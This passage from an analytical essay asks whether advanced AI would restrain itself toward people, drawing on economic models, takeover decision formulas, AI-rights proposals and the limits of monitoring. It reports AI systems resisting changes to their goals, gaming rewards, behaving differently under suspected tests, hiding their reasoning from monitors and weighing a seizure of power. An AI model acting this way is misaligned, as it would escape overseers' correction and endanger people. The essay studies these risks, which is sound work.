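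Missing records can distort the comparison further. Suppose another 15 of the places without a revolt also gave up the advantage, but so quietly that no historian recorded it. Then 20 of the 100 places without a revolt reformed, the same share as among places with a revolt, and the revolts made no difference.

Real evidence has both problems. The best-known slave revolt is the one that succeeded, in Saint-Domingue. Chenoweth and Stephan include failed campaigns, but only those with at least 1,000 participants, so they miss movements that governments crushed early. Aidt and Jensen's method is less vulnerable because it includes the years when countries did not extend the vote.

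Lists of reforms can also include events that were not reforms. Treisman dropped 46 of his initial 316 episodes because no identifiable democratic reform had taken place. One database dated Chilean democracy from 1909 only because enough men could by then meet the literacy requirement for voting.

All seven cases in the table involve at least some reform, so we cannot tell from them how often powerful groups keep their advantages. Corbett and colleagues count about twenty absolute or semi-absolute monarchies that still exist, and most of their rulers have not followed Bhutan's example.

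Quiet renunciations are harder to count. In 1791 Robert Carter, a rich Virginia planter, began to free more than 450 slaves, though no law required it. He is much less famous than the leaders of slave revolts, but historians know about him because he registered a deed. They are less likely to know about a planter whose conscience kept him from ever buying a slave, because he would have had no such deed to register.

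## When either account applies to advanced AI systems

AI developers hope to build systems that could take a great deal from people but are never inclined to. Such a system would be like a planter whose conscience kept him from ever buying a slave, and who therefore had no advantage to give up. If powerful actors hold back only under pressure, that hope is misplaced, and people will be safe only while they can resist or punish mistreatment. Some may instead hold back because of their own values, in which case people could be safe even alongside an AI system that nobody could stop. An AI system's "values" here are stable tendencies in how it acts, whether or not it feels anything.

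Pressure works when the affected parties can do something the dominant actor wants to avoid. In 2026 people can still switch off an AI system, retrain it or stop paying for it. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might evade all three. Even before then, ordinary people could lose their leverage over companies and governments that use AI instead of relying on them.

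### Why states and markets serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states and markets serve people partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the military and obey most laws without coercion. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues think this everyday dependence may protect people more than elections do.

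AI could weaken the protection people get from being needed, without attacking anyone and even if every AI system follows its instructions faithfully. If machines do most of the work, people earn less and have less power as customers. Governments then collect taxes from AI companies and have less reason to educate the public or keep it content. Automated surveillance and weapons replace officials and soldiers who might have refused orders, which makes protests easier to put down. A firm or country that kept people in these roles on principle would risk losing to rivals that didn't.

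Taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income would reduce poverty, but it would also make people depend on a government that no longer needed them.

The closest existing example is a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its people. Its rulers can buy the loyalty of elites and soldiers and pay less attention to everyone else. But Norway was already a democracy when it found its large oil reserves, and it has remained one, so good institutions may outlast the conditions that produced them. Norwegian governments still rely on Norwegian workers, taxpayers and soldiers, though, so Norway doesn't show whether those institutions would last if the state no longer needed people.

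In South Africa, Black workers' strikes hurt employers because mines and factories needed those workers. A strike against automated mines would have cost employers very little. Family ties help to protect pensioners and severely disabled people, whose labour governments don't need, but in a fully automated economy their relatives would also lose most of their leverage.

### Would a superintelligence leave people anything?

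Thompson (2025), an economist, asks in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* what would restrain a superintelligence that gave no weight to human welfare. In his model, the AI makes paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If the government can punish theft, and would rather pay for the punishment than accept the loss, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then removes people's protections from the model one at a time.

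Suppose no government can punish an AI system, but equally strong rivals control other areas and people can move there. If the AI takes everything, people leave and take some of their productive capacity with them. It may earn more in the long run by taking a little at a time.

If nobody can leave, a single dominant AI has an *encompassing interest*, meaning a stake in how much the people it rules produce. This gives it a selfish reason not to take everything, because people who lose all they produce will produce less the next year. Thompson borrows the idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why settled rulers tax their subjects rather than rob them as passing bandits do.

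The same calculation covers both situations. Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything now, and *s* the smaller amount it can then get in each later period. Let *T* be what it gets in every period if it takes only a moderate share. The discount factor *δ* measures patience: the AI values a unit of income next period as much as *δ* units today. Taking a moderate share forever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*), while taking everything is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). The AI therefore holds back when

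*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI holds back as long as *δ* is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan, but a system that expects its developer or a rival to replace it within a year has good reason to hurry.

In the bleakest version, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing only enough to live on, since the AI can't take goods that don't exist yet. An AI that wants more must then pay in advance. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's research on bandits and their trading partners in precolonial west central Africa.

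Thompson concludes that the worst outcome would occur only if people could not punish the AI, they could not leave, and the AI was impatient. This is more reassuring about whether people would survive than about how they would live. Thompson accepts that an AI with an encompassing interest could enslave people, but argues that it would have no reason for cruelty that reduced their output. An interest in output protects welfare only as far as welfare raises output, as was true for the slaves of British planters and is true for hens kept for their eggs.

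### If human output is worth almost nothing

Thompson's model assumes that people make something the AI wants and cannot get more easily without them. If AI systems and robots can do all the work, *T* and *s* both shrink towards zero, but *S* does not, because people still own land, metals and power stations that the AI could use.

Suppose that *S* is still 90, but *T* has fallen to 2 and *s* to 1. The AI now holds back only if *δ* is at least 88/89, or about 0.99. When *T* and *s* reach zero, the required *δ* is 1, and no AI that prefers income sooner will hold back. The option of leaving doesn't help people either, because a rival AI has no reason to compete for them if they produce nothing it wants.

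A more patient AI can be more dangerous to people. For example, a region might yield the AI 40 per period with people working there, and 60 from the next period onwards if the AI replaced them with machines at a one-off cost of 100. Before that cost, the gain from replacing them is 20*δ*/(1 − *δ*). With *δ* at 0.8 the gain is 80, so the people stay. At 0.9 it is 180, and the AI replaces them. Patience always benefits people in Thompson's model because the AI can choose how much to take from them but not whether to replace them.

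Thompson replies that people may keep a *comparative advantage*. Even if an AI does every job better than people, its time may be worth so much more in some jobs that it makes sense to leave the others to people. This is a sound argument for trade, but it does not guarantee a living wage. Suppose an hour of computing does as much routine work as a person does in ten hours. If computing costs £1 an hour, nobody will pay the person more than 10p an hour. If computing is so scarce that an hour of it is worth £1,000 in scientific research, the person's work is worth up to £100 an hour. But such high computing prices would encourage companies to build more computers, which would push wages down again.

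Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing people own but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. People could pay it to stop only if they had something it wanted, even though they would be willing to pay more as the harm got worse. The pressure account gives the least hope in this case, because people can neither threaten the AI nor buy it off.

### When an AI would gain from seizing power

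An AI that could take over would not necessarily gain by trying. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes several conditions for an AI to choose to try. It must be able to make and carry out long plans, and it must consider taking over as one of them. It must also care about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period for power to be useful. An AI that cares only about fetching a coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a month.

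Even then, a takeover has to be better than the alternatives. Let *p* be the chance of success, *W* the value of success to the AI, and *F* the value of a failed attempt. Let *A* be the value of its best peaceful option, and *h* how strongly it objects to what it would have to do, such as lying or killing. It attempts a takeover when

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *h* > *A*.

Suppose that success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and peace 80. If the AI has no objection to the methods, it tries whenever its chance of success is above 80%. If its objection lowers the value of trying by 15, the chance must be above 95%. If peace is also worth 90 instead of 80, the AI does not try even when success is certain.

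Pressure and values both matter in this calculation. Better security lowers *p*, and a good life under human law raises *A*. Training can increase *h*, or make the AI less ambitious so that it gains little from controlling the world.

Carlsmith mainly argues that many classic arguments for catastrophe assume a takeover would be very easy. When success is almost certain and the AI can choose among many methods, it can look for one it doesn't object to, and *h* falls to zero. In the example above, a slight preference for ruling rather than living in peace is then enough to motivate a takeover. But an AI that might fail, or that could succeed only by methods it strongly rejects, has much more reason not to try. Imperfect training might therefore be good enough for the weaker systems that come first, and those systems could help people make later ones safer.

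### Giving AI systems something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein want to make peace more valuable for both people and advanced AI systems. They think current law pushes the two towards conflict. A company owns its AI and has a strong reason to switch it off or reprogram it if the AI's goals are slightly wrong. An AI that expects this has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to act first.

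They describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. In a simple example, each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A person could give an AI computing time in return for a medical discovery, and a court could hold either side to the deal. No court could enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because nobody would be left to sue if it were broken. But billions of small deals would give both sides a reason to keep the peace. If each side gets 3 from mutual peace and could get 4 by attacking a peaceful opponent, trade that adds 5 to peace raises its value to 8, twice as much as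 attacking.

Trade makes peace possible in this example but does not guarantee it. If one side expects an attack, it still does better by attacking, which gives it 1 instead of 0. The gains from trade must also be at least 1 to be worth protecting, so the dilemma returns if people have almost nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein cite comparative advantage in response and expect trade to remain worthwhile for much longer than many people think.

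They are less hopeful about giving AI systems only a right not to be switched off. Such a right helps the AI only by making people worse off, and people cannot credibly promise to respect it as the AI becomes more capable. Threatening an AI with punishment is also of little use if it already expects to be switched off, but once it owns property, people can fine it.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, proposing that an AI legally own its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the computers it needs. The paper considers the objection that a superintelligence might accept such a contract only while it was still vulnerable. One answer is that AI systems would also want the contract's protection against each other. That gives them a reason to keep a contract among themselves, but it doesn't explain why they would keep people in it. The same problem arises in economists'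 model of the 1832 Reform Act, in which concessions made under a threat that will never return stop after the first one.

Rights could also make a dangerous AI harder to stop. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that the law already balances rights against public safety, and that people could still shut down an AI after a fair procedure. This might reassure an AI that it would be shut down only for serious misconduct, but it would not reassure an AI that planned such misconduct.

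A paper from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, proposes avoiding the question of AI rights by removing any features that might entitle AI systems to them, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197* (December 2026). Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects that this would damage the systems' alignment and make their relationship with people hostile. Salib and Goldstein's proposal avoids part of this dispute because it rests on human safety, not on whether AI systems can suffer.

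All of these bargains depend on courts that can enforce a judgment against an AI, so they are more likely to work with the first advanced systems than with one stronger than any government.

### An actor whose makers choose its values

Developers shape an AI system's dispositions before it has any power, which has no close parallel in history. An AI need not start with a privilege to defend, so training it to leave people alone could be much easier than persuading a planter to give up his slaves.

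AI developers have privileges to defend. A company could train an AI to be considerate towards its owners and ruthless towards everyone else. The AI would have no selfish motive, but the company would be a powerful group defending its own advantage. Developers also want systems that finish difficult tasks, and an AI with too many scruples might be less useful to them.

There are good reasons to think training can work. Large language models such as Claude and GPT first learn by imitating human writing, and most writers are not ruthless. Developers can then reward honest and considerate behaviour, and they can reject a model that behaves badly and try again, an option nobody had with planters. Even if most possible minds are dangerous, developers may still be able to build a safe one, just as manufacturers build working cars although most possible arrangements of car parts would not work.

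Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a similar view. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (December 2026), quotes him as saying that the right choices by AI companies and governments can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

### Why training might produce ruthlessness

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects superintelligence to be ruthless unless someone makes a breakthrough in alignment, the work of giving AI systems the intended goals. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026) starts from the premise that an AI that can run a company for years or invent a new science must have some way of finding actions that succeed. Byrnes thinks only two ways work in practice.

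One way an AI can gain abilities is by imitation, learning what a skilled person would do and then doing it. Byrnes credits imitation with almost all the abilities of current language models, and accepts that it doesn't make them ruthless.

The other is *consequentialism*, which here means having goals for the future and searching for actions that achieve them. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, tends to produce AIs that do this. Such an AI will exploit any gap between the score and what its designers meant. A penalty for lying can teach it to avoid getting caught, and a reward for making someone happy can teach it to drug them. People evolved social instincts that restrain this kind of search, but Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to build the equivalent into an AI.

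To illustrate the problem, Byrnes imagines millions of language models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, where they have to invent new sciences, as humanity did. He argues that they would have to decide which new ideas to keep based on whether the ideas worked. Over the centuries, results would matter more and more relative to the models' original imitation of people. He concludes that language models either never become superintelligent or do so by a method that makes them ruthless.

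One reader objected that people, most of whom have consciences, also invent things by pursuing goals. If a model can imitate human social behaviour, it might also imitate the human way of pursuing goals, including its scruples. Byrnes replied that models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not the learning that happens in between.

This reply depends on a view of language models that may already be out of date. AI systems have since contributed to surprising advances in breaking cryptography, and Mowshowitz warns against assuming that AI's abilities will be limited to some fixed list. If these advances still come mainly from imitation, Byrnes was wrong about how far imitation can go. If they come from reinforcement learning, his theory predicts that the systems are getting more ruthless. The newest Claude models attacked outsiders far less often in security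 tests than Claude Mythos 5 did, which counts against that prediction, though they may have improved partly because they suspected they were being tested.

Byrnes's argument is strongest for a future system that keeps learning for years after its developers stop correcting it. It explains why good behaviour in current models may not carry over to systems that learn differently, but it does not show that careful training must fail.

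### Would AI treat people as people treat animals?

How people treat animals is a discouraging precedent. People are far more capable than hens and can understand that hens suffer, yet they keep billions of them in poor conditions. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an economy run by AI to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence. Moral understanding in AI systems might protect people as little as human moral understanding has protected farm animals.

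AI developers can try to train concern for people into a system from the start, whereas hens had no influence on how people evolved. People had a taste for meat long before anyone asked whether eating it was right. How people treat hens is therefore weak evidence about how an AI system would treat people if its training succeeds. The analogy is more worrying if training fails, because the system might then have no more concern for people than people have for hens.

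Unlike animals, people can also argue, sign contracts and go to court, but this helps only if the AI has a reason to listen. An earlier abstract of *AI Rights for Human Safety* predicts that a right against needless harm, like the one people have given some animals, would do little to keep the peace between people and AI. A farmer can say that cheap eggs require cages, and an AI that wrote such a right for people into its own law could likewise decide for itself which harms were needed.

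A more hopeful reply is that a superintelligence might give up almost nothing by sparing people. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so an AI that could build in space might lose very little by leaving the planet alone. Even slight concern for people could then be enough. However, replacing Europe's remaining hen cages would also cost most people very little, and campaigners have still spent years trying to get it done. This suggests that a small sacrifice makes restraint easier but doesn't ensure that anyone will care enough to make it.

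Farming may also be the wrong comparison for an AI that needs nothing from people. People who clear a forest usually want the land and have no use for the animals living there, but the animals still lose their homes. An AI might harm people in the same way by covering farmland with power stations.

### What relying on trained restraint requires

Four conditions must hold before anyone can safely rely on an AI's self-restraint. Training must have instilled the restraint. People must be able to verify that it exists. It must survive further training and increases in the AI's power. And the developers must keep it even when a less restrained system would earn more money or give them an advantage over rivals.

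If each condition independently had an 80% chance of holding, all four would hold only about 41% of the time. The chances are not independent, since a careful developer is likely to do better on all four, but a system that meets only three can still be dangerous.

### Can anyone verify it?

Behavioural tests can provide evidence of a model's restraint but cannot prove it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every situation it might encounter. A model that behaves well in 10,000 independent tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that carried out a million similar tasks a day would fail about 300 times. This calculation only covers situations like those in the tests, and tests cannot safely include a real chance to take over.

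Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. OpenAI was surprised to find that models which often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still informative. But the models were doing ordinary work, where they had far less to gain from breaking the rules than they would from seizing power.

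Another approach is to read a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. It won't reveal a theft that a model plans without writing anything down, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

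Researchers therefore try to examine activity inside the model. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim mainly for a complete account of how a model works, but in December 2026 it announced that it was prioritizing work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These two leading teams no longer plan to wait for a complete account, though their decisions don't prove that one is impossible.

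Some of the new tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains how researchers train one copy of Claude to describe the activity and another to reconstruct it from the description. A good reconstruction suggests that the description contains the right information. But researchers cannot check the description directly, because nobody knows what the activity means. A description could be useful to the second copy and still mislead a human reader. Lindsey's team uses such tools in its monitoring but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

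The outlook may be better than these problems suggest. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, estimates that in one large language model about 90% of the signals from individual neurons have one main job. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (October 2026), calls this important progress but thinks some of the excitement was excessive. Researchers could also know what each part does without knowing what the whole system would do with an opportunity it has never had.

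The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that researchers still poorly understand how well many monitoring methods work, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. For now, verification can catch some bad behaviour, but it cannot show that a system would hold back if it were free to do as it liked.

### Will restraint last as AI changes?

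Developers frequently replace their models, and OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. More capable models are also better at detecting that a test is artificial, so a test that worked last year may be much less informative now.

Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals. Such resistance could protect good values from a thief who wanted to retrain a stolen model, but it could also protect bad values from a developer trying to correct them.

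It is even harder to test how a system would behave with greater power, because it may behave well only while it is weak enough for people to punish. Training could in principle solve the commitment problem, since an AI that cares about people would still have a reason to treat them well after they had lost the power to punish it. But people would have to know that it cared before they gave up that power, because they might not be able to correct the mistake if they were wrong.

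### Do developers keep their commitments?

Developers have kept some voluntary commitments and weakened others. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) covers an exchange between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin complained, among other things, that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, dropped a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei replied by listing costly steps Anthropic had taken, including delaying the release of Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

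Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot by taking these steps, but thinks that in several cases it had little choice. The dropped commitment is more relevant to self-restraint than most of the steps on Amodei's list, because it applied when caution might mean falling behind rivals. It also shows that a promise gives little protection when the company that made it can rewrite it. Neither list was meant to be complete, so we can't use them to estimate how often Anthropic keeps its word.

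OpenAI's record on outside evaluators is similarly mixed. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and in October gave it to six people from METR, a nonprofit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, promised in September to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, but Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the terms much weaker than Altman's pledge. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

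Mowshowitz also points out that nobody forced OpenAI to give the evaluators access. But it was under some pressure, because a competitor had acted first and OpenAI had made related commitments under a White House accord. A narrow agreement with credible evaluators is still better than none, and OpenAI may widen it later.

Amodei describes how recruiting can spread good practices between companies. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then usually become more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz worries that some recruits may just be saying what Anthropic wants to hear, but thinks the effects are usually good.

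Researchers who refuse to work for careless AI companies put pressure on them, much as campaigners put pressure on restaurant chains over eggs. This pressure has the weakness that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it depends on the companies needing talented people. According to Calvin's list, Claude already leads 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. As that share grows, these researchers will be easier to replace.

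### Which conditions hold in December 2026

The table separates conditions that give AI systems or their owners a reason to fear the consequences of mistreating people from conditions that would make an AI hold back even without such a reason. Trade and competition count as pressure because people can withdraw their work or take it elsewhere.

| Condition | Account it supports | Does it hold now? |
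|---|---|---|
| People can shut down or retrain an AI that harms them | Pressure | Mostly, though not always before it does harm |
| The AI changes its behaviour to avoid those costs | Pressure | Partly, but a system that expects a shutdown may resist instead |
| States and companies need people's labour, taxes and consent | Pressure | Yes, but AI is starting to reduce the need for labour |
| Rival AI systems compete for people who are free to leave | Pressure | Only in the sense that AI companies compete for customers |
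| Human output is worth more to an AI than replacing people | Pressure | Yes, since AI still depends on human workers, but this may not last |
| AI systems can own property and enforce contracts | Pressure | No |
| Training has instilled restraint | Voluntary | Partly, with better results in some newer models |
| People can verify that restraint | Voluntary | No, though they can detect some failures |
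| Restraint survives retraining and greater power | Voluntary | Unknown, and nobody can safely test the most important case |
| Developers keep restraint when it is costly | Voluntary | Sometimes, but they can rewrite their own commitments |
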